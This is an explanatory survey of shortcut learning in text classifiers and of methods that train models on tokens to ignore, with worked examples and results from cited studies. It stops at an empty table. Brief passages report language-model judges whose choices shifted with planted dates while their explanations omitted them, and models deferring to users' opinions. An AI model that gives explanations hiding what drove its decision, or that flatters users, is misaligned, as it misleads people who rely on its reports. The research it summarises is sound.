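# Counterexample supervision: training text classifiers on the tokens they should ignore

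## Shortcuts in text classifiers and the idea of marking what to ignore

Developers ordinarily train text classifiers on texts with their correct labels. Counterexample supervision adds a signal that the classifier must not base the label on certain words in those texts. The aim is a classifier that does not depend on words that merely happen to accompany a label in the training data, such as the name of a well-liked director in favourable film reviews. The term "counterexample supervision" is not established, and researchers have published the methods it covers under other headings, including "explanation regularisation", "annotator rationales" and "explanatory interactive learning".

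### How a classifier learns from labels

A text classifier assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for a comment. Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Most classifiers in this literature start from a pretrained language model such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa, which has learned general patterns of language from a large body of unlabelled text. The developer adds a small layer on top, called the classification head, and then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task. The language model turns a text into a list of numbers, and the head turns those numbers into one probability per class.

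Training also needs a measure of error, and the usual one is cross-entropy. For N training texts $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A text adds about 0.11 to the sum if the model gives its correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if that probability is 0.1. Training changes the model's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers L. The formula contains texts, labels and probabilities, but no term for the reason behind a label.

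*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the consequence with a training set of four film reviews. Three are positive and contain the word "performances". One calls the performances excellent, another strong and exquisite, and the third stunning. The fourth, "The movie was horrible", is negative.

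Suppose that a very simple classifier learns from these four reviews. It keeps one weight per word, all zero at the start, and adds up the weights of the words in a text to get a score for "positive". The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a word's weight is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\, w \in x_i} (p_i - y_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of "positive" and $y_i$ is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. Before training every $p_i$ is 0.5. "Excellent" occurs in one positive review, so its derivative is −0.5/4, or −0.125. "Performances" occurs in three, which makes −0.375. The first step therefore raises the weight of "performances" three times as far as that of "excellent". Later steps never reverse the order, because the only review that raises "excellent" raises "performances" too. (On the negative side, "movie" ends up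 with exactly the same weight as "horrible".)

This does no harm during training, where "performances" always predicts the correct label. But a test review might read "lackluster performances". Because "lackluster" never appeared in training, its weight is still zero, so the classifier relies on "performances" and predicts "positive".

Chew and colleagues' main experiment suggests that pretraining does little to protect a classifier from shortcuts, even though the model has already seen words like "lackluster". They filtered a set of Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative, and then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the result. The model scored 95.7% on test reviews with the same bias, but only 53.3%, little better than chance, on reviews from the unfiltered data that contained one of the two words. The same model, trained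 on an equally large unfiltered sample, reached 95.6% on those reviews. RoBERTa could therefore learn the task from reviews of this kind, but in the filtered set it could predict their labels from "book" and "movie" alone.

That was an extreme case because the two words always predicted the label. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tested weaker patterns. They planted actors' names in film reviews, one name for each sentiment, and trained the language model GPT-2 to classify the reviews. With planted names in 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the name associated with negative reviews replaced the original one. In a run with rarer names, an actor's name still lowered accuracy by four points even though it had appeared with the opposite label one time in five.

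### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a pattern that correlates with the label in the training data but fails to predict it where that correlation does not hold. A spurious token is a word or sub-word that correlates with a label without being a reason for it, as "performances" does in the four reviews. Shortcuts can also be features other than single tokens, such as sentence length.

Spurious correlations are hard to define. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, point out that standard statistical learning does not distinguish spurious from genuine associations, because both carry information about the label. They borrow a distinction from the study of causation, under which a feature is spurious if changing it would not change which label applies. For example, replacing "performances" with "costumes"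 in a glowing review leaves it positive, but replacing "excellent" with "dreadful" does not. The test is a good one, but it requires knowledge of the task that the labelled data does not contain.

*RAZOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2024) found that shortcuts still had no uniform definition and proposed a formal one. It defines a set of tokens in a text as a shortcut if the classifier gives those tokens alone the same label as the whole text, that label is wrong, and the set makes up no more than half of the text. The wrong-label condition is awkward because it makes "performances" a shortcut in "lackluster performances" but not in a review that praises excellent performances, even if the classifier relies on the word equally in both. To correct that reliance during training, one has to detect it in the second kind of text, where the prediction is right.

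A token can be spuriously correlated with a label in the data without a given model relying on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studies MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high for pairs with "never" as for pairs without it, but that alone does not show that a model trained on MNLI relies on the word. When Ravuru and Srivastava edited ten such patterns out of the texts and checked how the predictions changed, they found that BERT depended on nine of them and RoBERTa on six.

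### Rationales, attributions and attention

A rationale consists of the tokens that a person marks as the reason for a text's label. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) gives the example of a positive film review, where the rationale might be the words "great movie". An irrelevant token is one that the classifier is trained not to base its label on. People can mark irrelevant tokens directly, or a developer can treat everything outside the rationale as irrelevant. An irrelevant token need not be spurious, since a word like "were" may not correlate with any label.

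An attribution is a score for how much a token contributed to a model's prediction. One common method, LIME, deletes words at random, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Another takes the derivative of the model's output with respect to its input. A researcher can compare attributions with a rationale to see whether a correct prediction seems to depend on the right words. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) describes rationales as a tool for this check. The check is reliable only if the attributions are accurate, and different methods often produce different attributions for the same text.

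Models such as BERT and GPT-2 represent each token by mixing in information from other tokens, in proportions set by attention weights. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. BERT's classification head predicts the label from a special marker added to the text, so researchers who supervise attention usually work on the weights from this marker to the words, as Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *BERT, are you paying attention?*. Shortcuts can operate through attention. Eshuijs and colleagues traced much of the effect of their planted names to a few heads in GPT-2's later layers, which attended strongly to the name and pushed the output towards its label. Still, a high attention weight shows only that information flowed from a token, not that the information changed the answer.

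### What labels leave open

Suppose two words go with the same label in every training text. A classifier can use either word, or both, and make no mistakes. Neither the labels nor more labelled texts of the same kind will show which word is the reason for the label. Someone can supply that information by marking one of the two as irrelevant.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, showed this with images, where they could fully control the competing rules. They built five-by-five-pixel pictures in two classes. In one class, the four corners all had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule alone was enough to classify every picture, yet the network learned the corner rule each time they trained it from a new random start. They then marked the corners as irrelevant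 and added a penalty to the loss whenever the output was sensitive to them. The network switched to the top-row rule, even though the labels had not changed. This required marking about 5% of the training pictures, or as few as 50 pictures (0.2%) when every batch included marked examples.

This is a clean demonstration, but its setup favors the method. Only two rules were available, so ruling out one left the other. A real review has many words, and a classifier barred from using "performances" may well rely on another spurious token that nobody marked. Marking tokens to ignore narrows the classifier's options by an amount that depends on what is left unmarked.

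A classifier can also learn what to ignore without marked tokens. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) study one such method, invariant risk minimisation. It uses training data from several sources in which the strength of the shortcut differs, and favours features whose relation to the label stays stable across them. Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, it beat ordinary training by 7 to 58 percentage points on test texts where the shortcut was reversed, but did 2 to 12 points worse on texts that resembled the training data. Some loss on such texts is to be expected from any method that removes shortcuts, because the shortcut really does predict the label there. A developer who picks the model with the best score on held-out texts from the same source may therefore be picking the one that uses the shortcut most.

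### Two things called counterexamples

The idea of teaching a classifier from text that does not justify a label is nearly twenty years old. *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2016) credits Zaidan and colleagues with introducing rationales, the parts of a text that justify its label, in 2007. They trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to classify a text more confidently with its rationale than with the rationale removed. The text that remains after the removal does not justify the label. Later work developed this idea in two directions, and "counterexample" can refer to either.

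A counterexample can mean a set of tokens from a text that is presented to the model as a wrong reason for the label. Resck and colleagues call such a set a negative rationale. They draw its tokens at random from the text and train the classifier to give the correct class a higher score for the human rationale than for the random tokens. They aimed to make the model's explanations match human ones more closely and left the reduction of shortcuts to future work.

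The word "counterexample" can also mean a new training text, as it does in Teso and Kersting's *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018). In their system, CAIPI, a user sees the classifier's prediction for a text along with the words that seem to have produced it. If the prediction is right but some of those words are irrelevant, the user marks them. The program then adds label-preserving edits to the training data, which are copies of the text with the marked words changed and the label kept.

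Both differ from counterfactual data, with which they are easily confused. There the edit changes the label. Kaushik and colleagues paid people to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones, and the reverse, with as few changes as possible. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, automated the procedure by swapping words for their antonyms. A complaint about a free book that sounded boring becomes praise for a free book that sounded interesting, and "free" now occurs under both labels. Applied to one review from the running example, the procedures give:

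| Training item | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original review | The performances were excellent. | positive |
| Negative rationale | "the", "performances" | a wrong reason for "positive" |
| Label-preserving edit | The costumes were excellent. | positive |
| Counterfactual edit | The performances were dreadful. | negative |

A counterfactual edit keeps the spurious word and replaces the genuine one. If all three positive reviews in the four-review example had counterfactual versions in the training data, "performances" would occur equally often under each label, and its derivative at the first training step would be zero. A label-preserving edit replaces the spurious word instead, which adds examples where "excellent" appears without "performances" but leaves "performances" exactly as strongly tied to "positive" as before.

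### Four ways into training

Training can use information about irrelevant tokens in four ways. A contrastive loss, like that of Resck and colleagues, compares the model's score for the rationale with its scores for negative rationales. An attribution penalty, like that of Ross and colleagues, adds to the loss when irrelevant tokens have a large influence on the output. This penalty is closely related to explanation regularisation, which *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) describes as an extra loss on the differences between a model's attributions and human rationales. Altered texts, like those of CAIPI, change the training data rather than the loss. Attention supervision pushes the attention weights towards the rationale or away from the tokens the model should ignore.

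## How reliance on a shortcut is measured

Researchers usually measure a text classifier by its accuracy on a clean test set, made up of unaltered texts from the same source as the training data. The shortcut predicts the label in those texts too, so a classifier that relies on it may score almost the same as one that does not. Researchers therefore also test classifiers on texts where the shortcut fails, or edit single words and record which predictions change.

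### Test sets in which the shortcut fails

In a flipped test set, the shortcut appears with the opposite label from the one it had in training. For example, if "performances" appeared with praise in the training reviews, it appears with complaints in the flipped set. A group test uses ordinary texts and measures accuracy separately on those where the shortcut agrees with the label and those where it does not.

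An invented example shows how the figures fit together. A test set holds 1,000 reviews from the same source as the training data. The shortcut agrees with the label in 950 of them and disagrees in 50. A developer tests a classifier before and after adding counterexample supervision:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where shortcut and label agree (950 reviews) | 945 (99.5%) | 920 (96.8%) |
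| Correct where they disagree (50 reviews) | 5 (10%) | 30 (60%) |
| Correct overall (1,000 reviews) | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |
| Accuracy on a flipped test set | 10% | 60% |

The flipped set consists entirely of reviews like the 50 in the second row, so the example assumes the same accuracy there.

Overall accuracy stays at 95% because the second classifier makes 25 more errors in the large group and 25 fewer in the small one. A developer who looked only at that figure would conclude that the extra training had no effect. The first classifier's flipped accuracy of 10% is far below the 50% that guessing would give with two classes, which shows that it followed the shortcut over the rest of the text nine times out of ten, rather than just finding these reviews hard. The second classifier's flipped accuracy is 60%, so the shortcut influences it much less. It still has some influence, since the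 classifier errs on 40% of the reviews where the shortcut misleads and on only 3.2% of the others.

How good 60% is depends on what a classifier could achieve without the shortcut. It would be poor compared with the 95.6% that Chew and colleagues' RoBERTa reached after training on unfiltered reviews. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned language models to grade solutions to maths problems. Even the models trained on data without the shortcut reached at most 71.5% on the flipped test set, so 60% would be fairly good there.

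Some researchers mix the two groups equally in a test set and report the gap between them. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) put a marker at the start of every negative film review in a training set but no positive ones. A small Qwen2.5 model scored about 87% on the balanced test set before any fine-tuning and about 51% after fine-tuning on these reviews. A classifier that used only the marker would score 50%, because it would get one half of the test set right and the other half wrong. The gap has to be read alongside the accuracy, because a classifier that guesses at random also has no gap.

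Both tests require the developer to know the shortcut in advance and to find or write enough texts that contradict it. With only 50 such reviews, five more correct answers raise accuracy by ten points. The groups of texts may also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested language models on HateCheck, a collection of hateful and harmless sentences about seven protected groups. The models seemed to raise more false alarms for some protected groups than for others, but the difference largely vanished when Wang and Song compared sentences that were identical except for the group named. Most of the difference had come from sentences with reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some of the groups.

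### Swapping a single token

Comparing otherwise identical texts removes that problem. In a swap test the researcher replaces only the spurious token, for instance "performances" with "costumes", and counts how often the prediction changes. Let b be the share of texts that the classifier gets right only with the original token, and c the share that it gets right only with the replacement. In a task with two classes,

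$$\text{swap rate} = b + c, \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = b - c$$

The swap rate is therefore at least as large as any change in accuracy, and can be much larger. If b and c are both 10%, accuracy stays the same after the swap even though a fifth of the predictions changed.

A swap test needs no labels because, if the token is irrelevant, at least one of the two predictions must be wrong whenever they differ. But the test misses any error that both versions share, so a classifier that predicts "positive" for every text gets a perfect swap rate of zero.

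Swap rates from different test sets are also hard to compare. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how often eleven frontier language models changed a verdict after a user objected. The effect was several times larger for items near a model's decision boundary, so a test set with many borderline cases will tend to produce a higher rate. They also point out that a single rate doesn't distinguish corrected mistakes from abandoned right answers. Recording the change in predicted probability, as Ravuru and Srivastava did when they removed features from sentence pairs, at least preserves the size and direction of each effect.

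### Replacing half of the input

The counterfactual attentiveness test reverses a swap test. It changes something that should matter and checks that the prediction changes too. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) designed it for tasks with two-part inputs, such as MNLI, which pairs a first sentence (the premise) with a second (the hypothesis). The hypothesis alone often reveals the label. A model given only the hypotheses reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label.

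Elazar and colleagues tested whether classifiers that see both sentences use this shortcut. They took pairs that a classifier had labelled as entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise) or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from a random other pair. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so the correct label is "neutral". The attentiveness score is the share of predictions that change.

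Fine-tuned models scored between 47% and 82% for attentiveness on MNLI, so the weakest kept its answer about half the time even though the premise was gone. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset where the question alone is also highly predictive, every model scored above 97%. A strong correlation in the data was therefore a poor guide to what the models relied on. Accuracy was also a poor guide, since GPT-3's attentiveness on MNLI fell from 92.9% with no worked examples in the prompt to 62.0% with nine, while its accuracy rose.

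A classifier can also pass this test by using another shortcut. Two random sentences share few words, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will change its answer for that reason alone. When Elazar and colleagues added randomly paired sentences to the training data, T5-large's attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The model may have learned to use the premise properly, or it may have learned only to recognise unrelated pairs.

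The test also depends on random pairs being unrelated. In a hand check of SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, "neutral" was the right label for only 70% of the random pairs, and Elazar and colleagues dropped that dataset.

### Accuracy on texts from elsewhere

An out-of-distribution test uses texts from a different source or domain than the training texts, such as product reviews for a classifier trained on film reviews. A higher score on this test does not prove that the classifier has dropped a shortcut. Suppose the word "performances" occurs in 40 of 1,000 product reviews. If a classifier got all 40 wrong before a change in training and all 40 right afterwards, those reviews would add only four points to its accuracy. If accuracy rose by eight points, at least half of the gain, and possibly all of it, would come from reviews without the word. The shortcut may also hold in the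 new source, and dropping it could then lower the score.

An average score over all texts can hide reliance on a shortcut, so it is more informative to look at the texts that contain the suspect token. In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) used ANLI, a harder collection of sentence pairs, to test a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI. They compared the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on all pairs with its score on pairs containing a given token. The score was 77.8 overall, but 55.6 points lower on pairs with "not" in the hypothesis.

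A classifier can have low accuracy on texts containing a certain word even when that word is not spurious. In a test of sentiment classification, the same method flagged "worst" as a shortcut to "negative" because the score on reviews containing it was 25.4 points below the average, but "worst" is usually a good reason for a negative label. Haraguchi and colleagues explain that many neutral reviews mix praise with complaint, and that the model seems to pick up one and ignore the other. Training the model to ignore "worst" would be the wrong way to fix that fault.

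### Plausible explanations

Plausibility, the agreement between a classifier's attributions and human rationales, can be high even when the classifier relies on a shortcut. For example, a classifier might add up word scores and predict "positive" if the total is above zero. It gives "excellent" +3, "performances" +2, "lackluster" −1 and every other word zero. In "The performances were excellent", the largest attribution falls on "excellent", the word a person would mark as the rationale. But "lackluster performances" has a total of +1, so the classifier predicts "positive". Replacing "performances" with "costumes" lowers the total to −1 and changes the prediction, which shows that the classifier relies on "performances" even though its attribution for the first sentence was plausible.

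Conversely, a classifier can have low plausibility without using a shortcut if it relies on sound evidence that the annotator did not mark.

Language models can also explain a decision, but these explanations don't reliably show what influenced the decision. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models, most of them now outdated, choose the better of two answers and give a reason. They gave one answer an invented date of 1950 and the other 2025, then swapped the dates. On factual questions, the swap changed the rate at which GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, yet its explanations never mentioned the dates. Gemma 3 mentioned them in 46% of its explanations, and its choices still shifted by 37 points.

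### Shortcuts that are not single words

A flipped test set can be built around any pattern that a researcher can plant, including patterns with no particular word in them. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, sorted shortcuts into three classes, occurrence, style and concept, with seven types in all. They planted each type in training data and reversed it in a flipped test set. For example, they added "honestly" to none of the one-star restaurant and business reviews, to a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all the five-star reviews. The flipped set had it in every one-star review and no five-star review. BERT lost accuracy on all seven types:

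| Class | What went with higher ratings in training | Normal test | Flipped test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | the word "honestly" | 63.4% | 36.4% |
| Occurrence | any of 15 phrases such as "to be honest" | 63.5% | 44.8% |
| Occurrence | naming a country rather than a city | 65.0% | 38.1% |
| Style | formal rather than casual language | 60.8% | 41.5% |
| Style | imitation of Shakespeare rather than Hemingway | 60.4% | 33.3% |
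| Concept | remarks on a beer's aroma rather than its appearance | 78.8% | 66.4% |
| Concept | praise for the aroma, when the task is to rate the palate | 91.2% | 69.5% |

The first five rows come from the same five-star rating task and the last two from beer reviews with four possible ratings, so drops can be compared only within each set.

Token-level labels suit the occurrence class best. An annotator can mark "honestly" as irrelevant wherever it appears, and a list can cover its synonyms or the names of places, although the test texts named countries and cities that never appeared in training. Concept shortcuts are harder to label this way, because the annotator would have to mark whole passages about aroma, and the same word, such as "awesome", would be irrelevant in one sentence and the reason for the label in the next. The style class has no suitable tokens to mark, because the words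 that make a review formal include the ones that express its opinion.

A2R, one of the methods in the benchmark, picks out whole sentences as the rationale and predicts the label from them. When the shortcut was a sentence naming a country or city, A2R's F1 score, averaged over the classes, was 50.5 on the normal test and 50.1 on the flipped one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that A2R could leave that sentence out. When the shortcut was formal or casual language, the score fell from 51.1 on the normal test to 19.1 on the flipped one.

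Grammar can also act as a shortcut. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) describes a test of whether a model associates certain sentence structures with a subject area. Here again, the pattern does not depend on any single token.

### How current language models do

A larger model can rely on a shortcut more than a smaller one does. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, planting "honestly" in the reviews lowered F1 on the flipped set by about 4 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and by 56 points for the 13-billion version. Later measurements distinguish between reliance that comes from the fine-tuning data and reliance that comes from what the model learned earlier.

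Matton and colleagues tested six open models with up to 12 billion parameters, all much smaller than the leading models of 2026. In the maths task, each solution ended with a remark such as "I think this solution is incorrect". That remark appeared on 95% of the wrong solutions in the fine-tuning data and 5% of the right ones. In a second task, the models decided whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal. Men made up 95% of the attorneys in the fine-tuning data and 5% of the paralegals. The table gives the probability that a model correctly ranks a random pair of texts, one from each class, averaged over the six models. Random guessing would score 0.5.

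| Task and training | Shortcut as in training | Shortcut unrelated to label | Shortcut flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, prompted only | 0.948 | 0.549 | 0.113 |
| Maths, fine-tuned | 0.964 | 0.583 | 0.077 |
| Occupation, prompted only | 0.814 | 0.789 | 0.762 |
| Occupation, fine-tuned | 0.992 | 0.793 | 0.378 |

In the maths task, the models already deferred to the user's opinion before fine-tuning, and the skewed data made this only slightly worse. Their accuracy on the flipped set fell from 28% when prompted to about 6% after fine-tuning. In the occupation task, fine-tuning created most of the reliance. Where gender was uninformative, the fine-tuned models did no better than the prompted ones, although fine-tuning on balanced data raised the score to 0.950. The strength of the skew mattered a great deal. When it was 75% instead of 95%, the score on the flipped set was 0.837.

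The instructions used during fine-tuning can also affect how much a model relies on a shortcut. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned the ambiance had a high rating. This lowered accuracy on a test set with the pattern reversed, but most of the drop disappeared when the training prompts told the model to rely on the pattern.

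Swap tests have also found reliance in prompted models. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases for which they considered gender irrelevant. Changing one gender word in the prompt changed 25.1% of the answers overall, ranging from 9.7% for gout to 53.5% for hypertension. They did not change the summaries, so some of the effect could come from pronouns there that may have contradicted the prompt.

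The most recent of these models did better, but unevenly. In September 2026 Wang and Song prompted four commercial models suited to large-scale labelling to detect hate speech. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless sentences) above 95% on HateCheck, but their verdicts on hateful sentences sometimes depended on the group targeted. Each sentence template had seven versions that differed only in that group, and the verdicts were not all the same for 10.5% of templates with Hy4 Preview, 6.2% with DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% with GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% with MiniMax M3.1 Flash. These rates are higher than a swap between two groups would give. MiniMax had the most consistent verdicts but the lowest balanced accuracy, while DeepSeek had the highest balanced accuracy.

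Most of the inconsistency concerned women. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and it often described the statements about women as personal dislike. Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which names sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt, but the gap remained.

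## Where the labels of irrelevant tokens come from

Before a developer can train a classifier to ignore "performances", someone or something has to identify the word as irrelevant. People can mark it in the texts, it can fall outside a rationale that they marked for another purpose, it can appear on a fixed word list, or software can detect it. Marking words text by text takes the most human effort. Automatic detection takes the least, but it also flags many words that are good reasons for the label.

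### Words that people mark as irrelevant

In CAIPI, Teso and Kersting's system, the user marks irrelevant words only among those that seem to have produced a correct prediction. The user therefore spends no time on words the classifier already ignores. But each mark applies to a single text, so the user may have to mark a frequent spurious word many times.

Collecting one judgement per word for the whole dataset takes less work. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* to check the output of their detection software. They showed crowdworkers a word with sample sentences and asked, "does the word determine the sentiment in the sentence". Three workers judged each word, giving the answer that held for most of the sentences. Their intraclass correlation was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. Five sentences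 per word seem to be enough, since on a batch of 25 words, workers who saw five agreed 84% of the time with workers who saw every sentence.

However, a single judgement per word ignores context. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives the example of "Titanic", which is usually irrelevant to a review's sentiment but is relevant in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

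### Everything outside the rationale

Many datasets come with rationales, and a developer can treat all the remaining tokens as irrelevant, which produces many labels without further annotation. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) reports that rationales cover an average of 11.3% of the words in a set of 2,000 film reviews, so almost 89% of the average review would count as irrelevant. For Wikipedia comments that annotators checked for personal attacks, rationales cover 19.1% of the words.

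A comment that contains no attack has no rationale, because the annotator has nothing to highlight, and the rule would make every word in it irrelevant. To avoid this problem, *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes applying the rationale loss only to offensive or hateful texts that have rationales. Harmless texts then provide no token labels, although those are the texts where a group name can trigger a false alarm.

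Annotators also disagree about what belongs in a rationale. For HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset with three annotators per text, *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If only one of the three annotators marks a word, a majority vote labels it irrelevant. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) compares training on such hard labels with training on soft labels, which preserve the disagreement.

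Language models can now write the rationales. *Learning to Explain* used model-written rationales for SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts, and for CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Two people checked samples, and their agreement was 0.84 for sentiment and 0.64 for grammar. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.46 for HateXplain, because two people checking the same proposed rationale are likely to agree more than people marking a text from scratch. In medical coding, where a classifier assigns diagnosis codes to clinical records, *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) found that rationales from language models matched experts' marks better than either medical terms linked to the codes or the classifier's own explanations.

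*X-MuTeST* (2026) describes training in two stages. The first uses human rationales, and the second replaces them with the words that score highest under the system's own explanation method. This saves annotation, but a shortcut that the classifier still relies on could end up among the new targets.

All three of these projects use models to mark relevant text, so a token is irrelevant only by omission.

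### Fixed word lists

If a developer already knows the shortcut, a short list of words may be enough. Pruthi and colleagues built a dataset of biographies in which gender strongly predicted whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician, and listed the words a classifier should not use, such as "he", "her" and "mrs". In toxicity detection, the usual list contains names of social groups, and developers can penalise a classifier for attributing its predictions to them. Chew and colleagues report that in a sample of online comments, half of them toxic, 89% of the comments containing "gay" and 76% of those containing "black" were toxic.

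A list covers only the words its author thought of. In the same sample, 94% of the comments containing "Canada" were toxic, and few people would think to put that word on a list of vulnerable groups.

### Comparing a word's importance across datasets

Wang and colleagues built their software to find shortcuts that nobody has listed. It ranks the words that a trained BERT classifier seems to rely on, then tries to remove the words that are genuine reasons for the label in two further steps.

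The ranking uses the last layer's attention from the classification marker to each word. The software multiplies this weight by the probability of the predicted class, with a minus sign for negative predictions, then averages the results for each word and normalises them to give an importance $I_t$. Because a word that occurs only once or twice can get a high value by accident, the final score includes a penalty for rarity:

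$$\hat{I}_t = \log I_t - \frac{\lambda}{\log(1 + c_t)}$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of times the word occurs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for a word that occurs once is about ten times the penalty for a word that occurs 1,000 times.

In the second step, the same classifier processes texts from another source, such as restaurant reviews if it learned from film reviews. The software rescales each source's scores to between 0 and 1 and subtracts one set from the other. "Great" should matter in both sources, so its scores should largely cancel. "Spielberg" should rank near the top because it matters only for films. But "delicious" is also useful in only one of these sources, and it is a valid reason to call a restaurant review positive.

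The third step is meant to remove words like "delicious". The software replaces each candidate with related words and measures how much accuracy changes. If the word is a genuine reason, a synonym should work about as well, so the software drops candidates whose replacement makes little difference. In one negative review of a kitchen product, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction to positive.

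The table shows what share of the top 50 words the crowdworkers confirmed as shortcuts after each step:

| Dataset | Ranking by importance | Comparing datasets | Replacing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Every step helped or did no harm, but two-thirds of the final candidates for film reviews were still not shortcuts. A developer who used that list without checking it would train the classifier to ignore more good evidence than bad. The kitchen reviews were easier because the initial ranking was already mostly product words such as "utensils" and "Cuisinart".

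Precision also doesn't measure how many shortcuts the software missed. The biographies allow a partial check because the gender words were known in advance. Nine of the 12 were among the top 50 candidates, and six were among the top ten. The results depend somewhat on the settings. Raising λ from 4 to 10 replaced 44% of the top 50 words, although Wang and colleagues describe the method as not very sensitive to λ.

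Ravuru and Srivastava object that comparing datasets works only if at least one of them lacks the shortcut, and that datasets collected with the same annotation methods often share the same biases.

Wang and colleagues then masked the confirmed words in the training texts. Accuracy on reviews from other sources changed by −0.2 to +1.4 percentage points. In the biographies, masking cut the gap in accuracy between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9, but mainly because accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%. Accuracy for men also fell slightly.

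### How fine-tuning changes a word's neighbours

Chew and colleagues detect spurious tokens without a second dataset. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and tokens with similar lists are neighbours. Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" in RoBERTa included "film", "music" and "picture". After fine-tuning on the set of Amazon reviews in which every review containing "movie" was negative, they included negative words such as "flawed", "baffled" and "disappointing".

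The spurious score measures this shift. Let $n_i$ be a token's i-th nearest neighbour before fine-tuning and $n'_i$ its i-th nearest neighbour afterwards. With $f^*$ as the probability of "positive" from a reference classifier,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left| f^*(n_i) - f^*(n'_i) \right|$$

where K is 100. Expressed as a percentage, the score for "movie" was 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. For "film", which had no planted link to either label, it was 0.03 in both cases.

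The reference classifier in that experiment had learned from unfiltered data. A developer looking for unknown shortcuts has no such classifier, so Chew and colleagues used the possibly biased classifier as its own reference. Annotators confirmed 53% of the top 50 tokens for SST-2, 43% for the toxicity data and 40% for Amazon. The SST-2 figure is well above Wang and colleagues' 32%, but about half of the flagged tokens were still wrong.

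The same analysis suggests a remedy that needs no token labels. If fine-tuning damages the meaning of "movie", a developer can limit how much fine-tuning changes the language model. Chew and colleagues call this family of methods NFL, for "doN't Forget your Language". One version freezes the language model and trains only the classification head, and another also trains some prompt vectors that it adds to the frozen model. A third penalises changes in each token's representation. The fourth penalises changes in the parameters, by adding to the loss a multiple of

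$$\sum_j (\theta_j - \theta_{0,j})^2$$

where $\theta_{0,j}$ is a parameter's value before fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy on test texts with the same bias as the training data, and on unfiltered texts that contain a spurious token:

| Training | Amazon, same bias | Amazon, unfiltered | Toxicity, same bias | Toxicity, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
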